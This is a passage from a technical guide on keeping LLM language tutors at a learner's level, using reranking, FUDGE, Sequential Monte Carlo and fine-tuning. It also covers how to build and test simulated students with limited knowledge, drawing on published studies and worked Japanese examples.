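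If the drafts were independent and the program always recognised an understandable one, the result should have been much better. With a 60.6% chance that any one draft is too hard, the chance that all five are would be

$$0.606^5 \approx 0.08,$$

or 8%. The actual figure was about five times as high. Drafts from one prompt tend to resemble each other, and an easy word list can't tell the program whether a student will understand the whole reply. Tyen and colleagues' trial with learners of English had also found reranking largely ineffective, according to Jin and colleagues.

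In self-chat, reranking reduced Qwen's TMR from 15.7% to 14.7% and GPT-4 Turbo's from 15.0% to 13.1%. ControlError did not improve for either model, perhaps because the program compared only vocabulary. Qwen's reranked replies were very similar in length and fluency to those from the short prompt, which suggests that the drafts came from that prompt. If so, reranking drafts from the detailed prompt might work better than either method alone.

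### Steering each word with FUDGE

Five finished drafts may all contain 海水浴 because it was the natural word at that point in the sentence. FUDGE (Future Discriminators for Generation), a method that Yang and Klein introduced in 2021, acts at the moment the model chooses the word:

1. The chat model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit. Jin and colleagues kept the 50 highest.
2. A small classifier reads the text so far with each candidate added, and scores how likely the finished sentence is to be at the target level.
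3. The software combines the two scores, converts them to probabilities and picks a token.

The combined score is

$$\hat{y} = \lambda a + (1-\lambda)x,$$

where *x* is the chat model's logit, *a* is the classifier's logit for the target level, and λ (between 0 and 1) sets the strength of the control.

Suppose Haruka has written 昨日、友達と (yesterday, with a friend) and only two tokens are possible. The scores below are invented:

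| Next token | Chat model, *x* | Classifier for N5, *a* | Combined, λ = 0.25 | Combined, λ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 海水浴 (sea bathing) | 3 | −1 | 2.0 | −0.2 |
| 海 (sea) | 2 | 2 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Probability of choosing 海 | 27% | – | 50% | 90% |

Without the classifier, Haruka would choose 海 only 27% of the time. Mild control makes the two words equally likely, and strong control raises the probability of 海 to 90%. Unlike word blocking, the classifier still allows 海水浴. The reply in the student trial that mentioned going 海水浴 with friends came from the FUDGE version.

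The classifier has to judge unfinished sentences, so Jin and colleagues took sentences from graded Japanese web text, cut them at every possible point, and trained a ModernBERT model to predict the level of the complete sentence from each fragment. They used about 36,500 sentences per level, and training took 15.5 hours on one graphics card.

Strong control can make the chat model's replies less fluent. At λ = 0.8, the formula shrinks the differences between the chat model's own scores to a fifth. If the classifier scores two words as equally easy, a word that was 20 times as likely as the other under the chat model becomes only 1.8 times as likely. Keeping only the 50 best candidates limits the damage, since even an unlikely choice among them usually makes some sense. In the researchers' tests, fluency began to fall sharply when λ went above 0.9.

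In self-chat with Qwen2.5-72B, TMR fell from 15.7% with the short prompt to 13.3% at λ = 0.8 and 11.9% at λ = 0.9. Replies also became shorter, at about 75 tokens instead of 104, so the average reply at λ = 0.8 contained about 10 difficult tokens instead of 16.

The researchers used FUDGE with λ = 0.8 in the tests with students. The students understood 83.3% of rounds, compared with 58.3% with the detailed prompt. The share of unknown words was 8.0%, still above the usual 5% limit. The students gave FUDGE the best scores for how much they understood (7.67 out of 10) and how little effort it took (4.67). Its naturalness score of 7.33 was close to the reranked drafts' and higher than the detailed prompt's 6.50.

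The difference from the detailed prompt is 25 percentage points, with an approximate 95% confidence interval of 5 to 45 points if all rounds are independent. If rounds in the same conversation had a correlation of 0.2, the interval would widen to roughly −4 to 54 points, which includes zero. The evidence for the 44-point improvement over the short prompt is stronger, because its interval under the same assumption is roughly 15 to 73 points.

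The classifier may also explain why FUDGE showed no meaningful drift, since it applies the same pressure to every token no matter how long the conversation gets.

### Controlling grammar with several partial replies

FUDGE can also make a model use particular grammar. Glandorf and colleagues compared it with other methods on Llama 3 8B, asking for between one and six English grammar skills in a reply. GPT-4o rated how appropriate the replies were:

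| Method | Requested grammar included | Appropriateness (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 43.2% | 4.45 |
| Fine-tuning | 51.5% | 4.09 |
| FUDGE | 59.3% | 4.31 |
| Fine-tuning and FUDGE | 63.7% | 3.45 |

FUDGE produced more of the target grammar than fine-tuning and harmed the replies less. Combining the two produced the most target grammar but made the replies much less appropriate. FUDGE also needs a trained classifier for every skill. The researchers estimated that labelling examples for the whole English Grammar Profile would take more than 1,200 hours.

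*Grammar Control for Language Learning with Sequential Monte Carlo*, from October 2026, replaces the classifiers with short programs that people can read and edit. A program for "enjoy" followed by an -ing form, for example, looks for "enjoy" while the model is writing and checks the grammar once the sentence is complete. The aim is to sample from

$$\pi(x) = \frac{p(x)\,\varphi(x)}{Z},$$

where *p*(*x*) is the model's usual probability of writing reply *x*, φ(*x*) is 1 if the reply meets the requirement and 0 if it doesn't, and *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. In other words, the model should write as it normally would, but only replies that pass the check.

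Calculating *Z* would require summing over every possible reply, so the method approximates it with a set of partial replies, called particles. Suppose the method keeps eight particles for Haruka, and a program checks them for words outside her list. The model extends each particle by one token. If three now contain 海水浴, which isn't on the list, the method drops them and continues from copies of the others. It repeats this until the replies are finished, then sends the one with the highest weight. With reranking, the program would have checked for the word only after the model had written all eight replies in full.

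The improvement was largest for small models. With eight particles, the share of Qwen 2 0.5B's replies that contained the target grammar rose from 58% to 98%, slightly above the 96% that Llama 3.3 70B, a model 140 times larger, achieved with prompting and checks. With vocabulary also limited to about 3,400 word forms at A2 or below, the small model still reached 94%.

They then repeated Glandorf and colleagues' harder test with Llama 3.1 8B. A different judge scored both sets of replies, so the figures aren't comparable with the table above. FUDGE included 69.1% of the requested grammar, while the new method included 71.6% with eight particles and 78.1% with 32. The new method's replies were somewhat less appropriate, scoring 3.94 out of 5 with either number of particles, compared with 4.31 for FUDGE.

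Using more particles also takes more computation. With 32 particles, Llama 3.1 8B wrote 60 words a minute, below the 70 to 90 that language learners typically read. All the other combinations tested with up to 32 particles stayed above 100 words a minute.

These grammar scores measure whether a structure appears, but Haruka needs to keep difficult structures out. The vocabulary check is closer to what she needs because it sets an upper limit. A developer could write similar checks against passive and causative verbs in Japanese, but the study covered only single replies in English and relied on grammar tools that are less mature for most other languages. A strong model may not need this help to include simple grammar. With only a prompt, GPT-5.4 succeeded with 95.4% of A1 skills and 97.3% of A2 skills.

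### Training the model

Fine-tuning changes the model itself, so the student doesn't have to wait for extra drafts or a classifier. Malik and colleagues showed in 2024 that it could make open models comparable with GPT-4 at writing stories for a given CEFR level. They trained the models on GPT-4's output and then used reinforcement learning, with a reward based partly on a program's prediction of the story's level.

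CEFR labels are too vague for precise control, so Xu and colleagues trained models to follow numerical targets. They took about 18,000 conversations from an English-practice app for Chinese schoolchildren, had Qwen-plus write replies at six levels, and measured each reply on the 11 features used in their difficulty score. This produced about 100,000 examples, each pairing a reply with its measurements. They then trained the models to prefer good replies, using 30,000 pairs of good and bad ones.

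A developer can then set one difficulty value, which the software converts to targets for all 11 features. On a 0-to-1 scale, the average difficulty of Qwen2.5 7B's replies ranged from 0.073 to 0.883, compared with only 0.210 to 0.679 when the same model was trained with CEFR labels. Replies with the same target also varied about half as much in difficulty as they did with CEFR labels.

At the easiest setting, only 87.2% of replies were natural and completed the assigned task, compared with 95.3% at the next setting. Some tasks needed a long sentence, such as saying why one likes drawing mountains and asking for an opinion about drawing in the park. Removing the target for reply length improved the results, while removing the share of simple words harmed them most. For Haruka, this suggests being strict about vocabulary but somewhat flexible about length.

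Training on level labels does not guarantee good control. *Conversational Control with Ontologies for Large Language Models* fine-tuned seven open models on English sentences labelled by a decision tree that was only 66% accurate. Llama 3 8B had the best result, with its average error falling from 2.42 CEFR levels to 1.22. That is a large improvement, but a tutor that is off by more than a level on average is still unsuitable for a beginner.

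The same study set the conversation's target to the highest level the user had shown so far, so the target could rise but never fall. Under this rule, one difficult word that Haruka's student had looked up could make all her later replies harder.

Training can improve a tutor's teaching without controlling its proficiency level. In *TACT*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-4B to choose among 13 teaching moves, such as giving a hint, correcting a mistake or acknowledging an answer. They trained it first on 260 real English lessons, then with reinforcement learning, using another model as the judge. On their own test of 78 lesson situations, its score rose from 0.629 to 0.832, just ahead of the much larger qwen3.7-max (0.829). The share of replies that gave away the answer or helped too much fell from 34.6% to 2.6%.

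The test used much the same criteria as the training, so it probably favoured the new model. A blind trial with 50 learners of English found a smaller gain, from 5.15 to 5.54 out of 7. The lessons came from learners at B1 and above, and the study did not measure whether the language suited their level. This kind of training could help Haruka decide when to ignore a mistake, but she would still need a separate limit on vocabulary and grammar.

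These studies also don't show whether fine-tuning prevents drift, because their automatic tests scored one reply at a time. There is some evidence that it helps with personas. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* reports that Abdulhai and colleagues (2025) rewarded consistency over whole conversations and reduced inconsistency by more than 55%.

### Choosing a remedy

The naturalness scores below come from different studies and scales, so they allow only rough comparisons:

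| Remedy | Access needed | Cost and delay | Naturalness or quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder or reinjection | Any chat model | A few to several hundred extra tokens, almost no delay | Not tested |
| Specific correction | Any chat model | A program or one extra model call, which can run while the student reads | Not tested |
| Five drafts | Any chat model | About five times the output, and the student waits for the slowest draft | 7.50 out of 10 from students |
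| FUDGE | Scores for each possible token | A trained classifier, plus 50 checks for every token | 7.33 out of 10 from students |
| Sequential Monte Carlo | Control over each step of generation | Several replies in parallel, slower with more particles | 3.94 out of 5 for appropriateness, from GPT-4o |
| Fine-tuning | A model the developer can train | Data and training in advance, little or no extra delay | Depends on the data and target, worse at Xu and colleagues' easiest setting |

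Reranking and rewriting both delay the reply, because the software must check the whole text before the student sees any of it. In a spoken conversation, this delay may be more noticeable than the extra cost.

For Haruka, a developer could proceed in this order:

1. Check when the problem begins. If her first replies are already too hard, improve the system prompt or try a stronger model before adding reminders.
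2. If she starts at N5 and drifts later, send a specific correction whenever a reply exceeds the limits. If no reliable check is available, repeat the full prompt every four rounds, as in the ADHD study's fixed schedule.
3. If occasional difficult replies still reach the student, check each one before sending it and request a rewrite when it fails. Try several drafts only if one rewrite is often not enough, and include the quality of the reply in the choice. Store only the version that the student sees.
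4. If vocabulary remains too hard and the developer runs an open model, try FUDGE. Start with mild control and increase λ until students understand enough, while checking that the Japanese still sounds natural. Sequential Monte Carlo is a better fit if the limits are explicit rules that a program can check.
5. Consider fine-tuning if many students need the same levels, if there is enough suitable dialogue to train on, or if the tutor must run on a small device. Test the trained model in long conversations before removing the other checks.

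At each stage, the developer should compare the new version with the previous one on the same conversations, then try both with a few students. If a specific correction keeps Haruka's replies understandable for a full practice session, the developer has little reason to pay for five drafts or train a classifier.

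## Asking the model to play someone of limited ability

Haruka only has to speak simply, but a model playing a learner also has to make believable mistakes and hide what a beginner wouldn't know. Suppose a trainee teacher wants to practise with a model playing Ben, a student in his first term of Japanese. Checking the replies against a word list isn't enough to tell whether Ben is convincing, because a reply with a TMR of 0% can still show knowledge that he doesn't have.

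### Simple words, expert reasoning

Arithmetic provides the clearest examples. Xu, Beigman Klebanov and Mikeska (2026), in *Too Smart for Its Own Good?*, studied simulated pupils that teachers use to practise questioning. One pupil, a third-grader named Raphael, has worked out 325 − 74 as 351. He got this answer because, according to his knowledge profile (the part of the prompt that sets out what he knows and misunderstands), he takes the smaller digit from the larger in each column and doesn't understand borrowing.

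When a teacher asked how many apples would be left if someone took 30 from 325, the model replied, "You would have 295 apples." A child could have written that sentence, but the answer is correct, and Raphael's method would have given 315. In another reply, the model said that it had gone wrong "by subtracting the smaller digit from the larger one each time". The words are fairly simple, but this is a teacher's diagnosis, and a child who could give it would probably have stopped making the mistake.

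Both replies are examples of competence leakage. Xu and colleagues call the first knowledge leakage and the second metacognition leakage, which covers noticing an error or learning from the conversation when the profile rules it out. A simulated learner can also know too little. When a teacher asked Raphael to take 70 from 120, the model answered "I don't know", although his method gives 150. Making the model generally worse at the subject would therefore not make it play Raphael more accurately.

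### The competence paradox

Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models*, describe the underlying difficulty as a competence paradox, in which a broadly capable model has to behave like someone who knows only part of a subject. Raphael gets 351 because he has no better method, but the model has to write 351 while it still has the correct method available and after training that favoured correct answers. The researchers argue that a model can't unlearn things on request, so expert knowledge keeps influencing replies that are supposed to come from a novice.

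One proposal is for developers to write an "epistemic state specification" for every simulated learner. The specification sets out what the learner knows and can use at a given moment, what causes the learner's errors, and how teaching changes any of this. The developer can then check the learner's replies against the specification. The learner should apply a misconception wherever it is relevant and make the same resulting errors across similar questions and over many turns. On everything else, the learner should perform at the stated level, without expert shortcuts or random mistakes.

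The proposal also includes five labels for how fully a system specifies its learner. Applied to Ben, they might look like this:

| Level | What the developer specifies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| E0 | Nothing definite | Ben is a weak student |
| E1 | Fixed knowledge, skills or errors | Ben knows 150 words and no past tense |
| E2 | Knowledge that follows a course | Ben can use the past tense after the chapter that teaches it |
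| E3 | Stable misconceptions that cause the errors | Ben thinks the particle に marks every place |
| E4 | A learner state based on data from real students | Ben's errors come from a model trained on one student's essays |

The paper proposes this for reporting and doesn't test whether a fuller specification produces a better simulation. A label also describes only what the developer intended. Raphael's profile seems to fit E3, but the model still answered 295.

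### A bare label: "weak student"

In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested the least specific kind of prompt. They gave 21 models, from Llama 2 7B to GPT-5, questions from a US medical licensing exam, a Cambridge English reading test and both parts of the SAT, a US college admissions test. One version of the system prompt told the model that it was a weak student with low proficiency in the subject. Other versions described an average or a good student, and a baseline gave no level.

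The label hardly changed the scores. These are the percentages of correct answers without a label and as a "weak student":

| Model | Medical exam | English reading | SAT reading and writing | SAT maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 89.5 → 90.6 | 91.9 → 92.2 | 88.8 → 91.5 | 90.4 → 90.5 |
| GPT-5 | 94.6 → 93.9 | 95.8 → 95.7 | 97.6 → 97.8 | 92.4 → 91.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 96.1 → 96.6 | 93.3 → 91.9 | 96.4 → 95.9 | 91.4 → 91.9 |

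GPT-4.1 scored slightly higher on all four tests when asked to play a weak student. Across the 84 combinations of model and test, the weak-student label lowered the score in 47, raised it in 35 and made no difference in two.

The models also did well on questions that students find hard. Of the third of medical questions that were hardest for real students, 70.4% were answered correctly by more than 90% of the models. In a separate task, the models estimated each question's difficulty. Averaging their estimates across the student labels raised the correlation with real difficulty from 0.28 to 0.35, but Li and colleagues attribute this to averaging out noise, not to successful role-play.

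The experiment varied only the label. The researchers left out any description of a weak student to see how the models would interpret the words. The message asked for a step-by-step solution and a final answer, and nothing told the model to make mistakes, so it could reasonably try to answer correctly. More specific prompts can do better. In *Toward a Benchmark for Controllable Simulation of Imperfect Students*, instructions combined with examples brought simulated pupils close to a requested skill profile.

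A lower score alone would not be enough, though. Li and colleagues describe earlier work by Hayakawa and Saggion (2024) in which prompting a model to imitate language learners at different CEFR levels could lower its reading score but did not reliably reproduce learners' errors.

### Misconceptions that disappear when the teacher objects

A simulated learner also has to respond believably to teaching. Do, Sonkar and Sachan (2026), in *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?*, tested what they call misconception faithfulness: whether the learner keeps a mistaken belief until the teacher addresses it. They gave seven models a maths problem and a wrong answer, and told each model that it was a student who believed the answer was correct. The teacher then responded in one of three ways:

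- Targeted feedback addressed the misconception behind the wrong answer.
- Misaligned feedback addressed a different misconception that was plausible for the same kind of problem.
- Generic feedback said only that the answer was wrong and asked the student to try again.

A faithful student should usually correct the answer after targeted feedback and seldom after the other two. The researchers measured this with the Selective Flip Score:

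$$\text{SFS} = F_T - \tfrac{1}{2}(F_M + F_G)$$

Here $F_T$, $F_M$ and $F_G$ are the shares of students who switch to the correct answer after targeted, misaligned and generic feedback. A perfectly selective student scores 1. On a set of arithmetic problems, the models did as follows:

| Model | Targeted | Misaligned | Generic | SFS | SFS with extra instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73% | 68% | 59% | 0.09 | 0.14 |
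| Llama 3.3 70B | 91% | 89% | 73% | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| Qwen3 4B | 94% | 93% | 92% | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Qwen3 80B, Instruct | 95% | 94% | 93% | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Qwen3 80B, Thinking | 96% | 95% | 95% | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 95% | 94% | 92% | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 96% | 94% | 93% | 0.02 | 0.02 |

The five models other than Llama abandoned the wrong answer over 90% of the time, whatever feedback the teacher gave. Their replies often sounded thoughtful. In one problem, the student had given a solution to |*x* + 1| = −14, which has no solution. The misaligned feedback was about splitting an absolute value into separate terms, but Qwen3 80B Thinking replied that it had forgotten an absolute value can't be negative. The teacher hadn't mentioned this, so the model had evidently solved the problem itself.

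The study varied only one detail of the prompt, an extra instruction that asked the model to consider whether the feedback connected to how it had approached the problem. With it, the Llama models improved slightly on arithmetic, but on a second set of questions one improved by 0.01 and the other got worse by 0.03.

Neither prompt stated the misconception, which makes the test harder than necessary. A model given only its answer, 13, can't easily judge whether feedback addresses its mistake. Do and colleagues partly address this by also testing a version in which the model first explained its answer. Several of the stronger models described the intended misconception well, then abandoned it as soon as the teacher objected. The study doesn't show what would happen if the prompt stated the misconception as a rule to follow. It also has no comparison with real students, some of whom would find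 their mistake after hearing only "try again".

### Leakage with a full knowledge profile

Raphael's prompt did state the misconception, along with what he should say in particular situations. Xu and colleagues analysed 130 conversations between human teachers and pupils with profiles like his. GPT-4o played a first-grader learning addition, and GPT-5.3-chat played Raphael and a fifth-grader identifying a mystery powder. Human reviewers marked 488 of the pupils' 3,339 messages, about 15%, as breaking the profile. The true rate is probably lower, because the researchers included only conversations with at least one violation.

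Knowledge leakage accounted for 66.9% of the violations in subtraction, 55.4% in science and 36.5% in addition. Metacognition leakage added another 8 to 12%. Leakage occurred even though Raphael's replies averaged only 5.2 words.

The researchers then took situations in which GPT-5.3-chat had shown too much competence and tested how often it would break the profile again. The pupil's profile stayed the same, while the conversation before the teacher's question varied:

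| Conversation before the question | Subtraction | Science |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.7% | 21.6% |
| Original transcript, placed in the system prompt | 90.0% | 47.1% |
| Original transcript, as ordinary turns | 88.3% | 37.3% |
| New conversation, with the model writing all the pupil's replies | 70.0% | 33.3% |

So testing a persona with isolated questions would have missed many failures. But the experiment probably overstates the effect of conversation in general. The researchers had picked these transcripts because the same model broke the profile right after them, so replaying them recreates conditions already known to cause failures. The new conversations are a fairer test, and they raised the rate much less. The percentages are consistent with 20 subtraction cases and 17 science cases, each run three times, which would make the increase five replies out of 60 in subtraction and six out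 of 51 in science.

Among GPT-4o, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.5, more capable models generally leaked less on the same test. Asking GPT-5.5 to reason at length slightly reduced leakage on isolated questions but somewhat increased it when a conversation came before the question. Small differences may not be reliable, because language models judged most of the replies and human reviewers agreed with 81% of the judgements they checked.

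These results show that a careful profile doesn't prevent leakage. Every condition used the full profile, so the experiment didn't test whether it worked better than "weak student" would have.

### Planning several steps at a time

Simulated learners can also lose their profiles gradually, as the ADHD personas did. Radmehr, Zhao and colleagues (*To Align Long, Plan Short*, 2026) studied this in two learning environments, a tug-of-war game about forces and a simulated pharmacy. They grouped real students by behavior, such as how many tests they ran, and asked models to imitate each group over sessions that often lasted 30 to 40 actions and sometimes far longer.

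One version of the simulated student chose each action with a new prompt containing the profile and a summary of the session so far. The other, called ALPS, had a planner that used the profile to set targets for the next part of the session. A second component, which was not given the profile, chose actions to meet those targets. The planner then received a summary of what had happened and wrote the next plan.

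With GPT-OSS-120B, the students that chose one action at a time stopped becoming more recognisable or drifted towards chance, meaning that their behaviour revealed little about the assigned profile. The students with plans became easier to recognise as the session went on. The study also varied the detail in the prompt. This is the share of GPT-OSS-120B's sessions that passed a check for both the right profile and realistic behaviour:

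| Profile in the prompt | Pharmacy, one action at a time | Pharmacy, with plans | Game, one action at a time | Game, with plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Description | 37.3% | 76.3% | 19.5% | 30.2% |
| Description and numerical ranges | 37.7% | 78.8% | 21.3% | 62.7% |
| Description and three example sessions | 39.7% | 90.5% | 20.5% | 43.2% |
| All of these | 39.6% | 95.6% | 20.6% | 69.7% |

Extra detail made almost no difference when the model chose one action at a time, but it helped considerably when the model planned. This is probably because the details describe a whole session. For example, "runs 10 to 15 tests" is useful for planning but doesn't help much in choosing the next action.

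The benefit depended on the model. With plans and numerical ranges, 67.3% of Qwen3 8B's pharmacy sessions passed, but adding the examples lowered this to 41.9%, perhaps because the prompt became too long for a small model. Even the successful simulated students were too much alike. With every detail included, GPT-OSS-120B's planned sessions resembled those of only about 10% of the real pharmacy students and 35% of the game players.

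These profiles describe habits rather than gaps in knowledge, and the students clicked through tasks instead of holding a conversation. The idea would still be easy to try with Ben, by using a separate prompt every four replies to plan which mistakes he will make and what he will fail to understand.

### Simulators trained on real learners

Training can change how a simulated student responds to correction. Do and colleagues trained two small models on synthetic examples in which students corrected themselves only after targeted feedback. On arithmetic, this raised Qwen3 4B's SFS by 0.555 and Llama 3.1 8B's by 0.447. On the second set of questions, the gains were 0.250 and 0.090.

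Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *StudentSim*, instead used records of real people. They first trained Qwen3 4B on many learners in one subject, then trained a separate copy for each of 60 individuals. The second stage needed only 73 records for a learner of English and 153 for a maths student. For comparison, the researchers gave GPT-5.4 each student's profile in the prompt. All scores run from 0 to 1:

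| Subject | Matches the student, GPT-5.4 | Matches the student, StudentSim | Follows guidance, GPT-5.4 | Follows guidance, StudentSim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess (30 players) | 0.232 | 0.515 | 0.719 | 0.907 |
| English writing (15 learners) | 0.514 | 0.562 | 0.595 | 0.642 |
| Maths (15 students) | 0.612 | 0.638 | 0.710 | 0.918 |

The first pair of scores measures how well the simulator reproduced the student's moves, answers or pattern of writing errors. StudentSim had a large advantage in chess but only a small one in English, the subject closest to Ben's. The untrained Qwen3 4B scored 0.513 in English, about the same as GPT-5.4, so the much larger model was no better at reproducing a particular learner's mistakes.

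The second pair shows how often the simulator reached the right answer after correct guidance. A simulated student that accepts every correction would score well on this measure, and the study didn't include misleading guidance. StudentSim's 0.918 in maths therefore doesn't show that it avoids the problem Do and colleagues found. The measure also compared the simulator's answers with the correct answers, not with what the real student did next.

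### Specifying and checking Ben

Most teachers won't have suitable records to train on, so a knowledge profile is the practical starting point. Ben's could look like this:

> You are Ben, a university student in your first term of Japanese. Your teacher is practising how to help you. Stay in role, even if the teacher asks about something Ben doesn't know.
>
> - You know about 150 everyday words and the polite present and past forms of common verbs. You use に correctly with 行く and 来る. You know で only for transport, as in バスで行きます.
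> - You think に marks every place, so you write 公園に遊びました and 図書館に勉強します. If the teacher asks why, say that に goes with places.
> - You have not learned て-forms or plain forms. If the teacher uses one, say which part you recognise and ask about the rest.
> - If the teacher explains that で marks the place where you do something, start using it, but sometimes slip back to に. If the teacher only says that you are wrong, or corrects something else, keep using に.

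The correct sentence for playing in the park is 公園で遊びました. The profile gives the wrong rule and two examples of it, so the model can apply the rule to new places. The last point covers learning. In Raphael's profile, by contrast, he may follow a teacher's directions for a moment but goes back to his old method on the next problem.

To check Ben, the developer can ask questions inside and outside his stated knowledge. Giving the task in English avoids revealing the particle:

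| Question | What Ben should do | What would be a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Say that you went to school. | Write 学校に行きました | "I don't know", or a random error |
| Say that you played in the park. | Write 公園に遊びました | Using で correctly |
| What does 食べてもいいですか mean? | Recognise "eat" and ask about the rest | Translating it as "May I eat?" |
| Why did you use に? | Say that it goes with places | Explaining that actions take で |

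The full test could work as follows:

1. Write about ten versions of each question with different words, so that Ben can't pass by repeating the examples in his prompt.
2. Ask them in a new conversation, then after 5, 10 and 20 rounds of a lesson. Use a separate copy of the conversation for each question, so that the questions don't affect one another. The model should write all of Ben's earlier replies itself.
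3. At each point, wait for a wrong に and try three kinds of feedback in separate copies. Correct feedback explains で. Misleading feedback blames the verb, which was fine. Generic feedback only asks Ben to try again.
4. After the correct explanation, ask about a different place to see whether Ben has learned the rule or only repaired one sentence.
5. Repeat everything with a prompt that says only "You are a weak beginner in Japanese", to find out whether the profile is helping.

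Suppose Ben switches to で in 16 of 20 tests after the correct explanation, in 5 after misleading feedback and in 3 after generic feedback. His SFS is 0.80 − ½(0.25 + 0.15), or 0.60. A report should also include the three rates, because Ben would score zero whether he always switched or never did, whatever the feedback.

The right rates for a believable first-term student are unknown. A teacher with access to a beginners' class could give a few students the same three kinds of feedback and use their responses to set Ben's targets.
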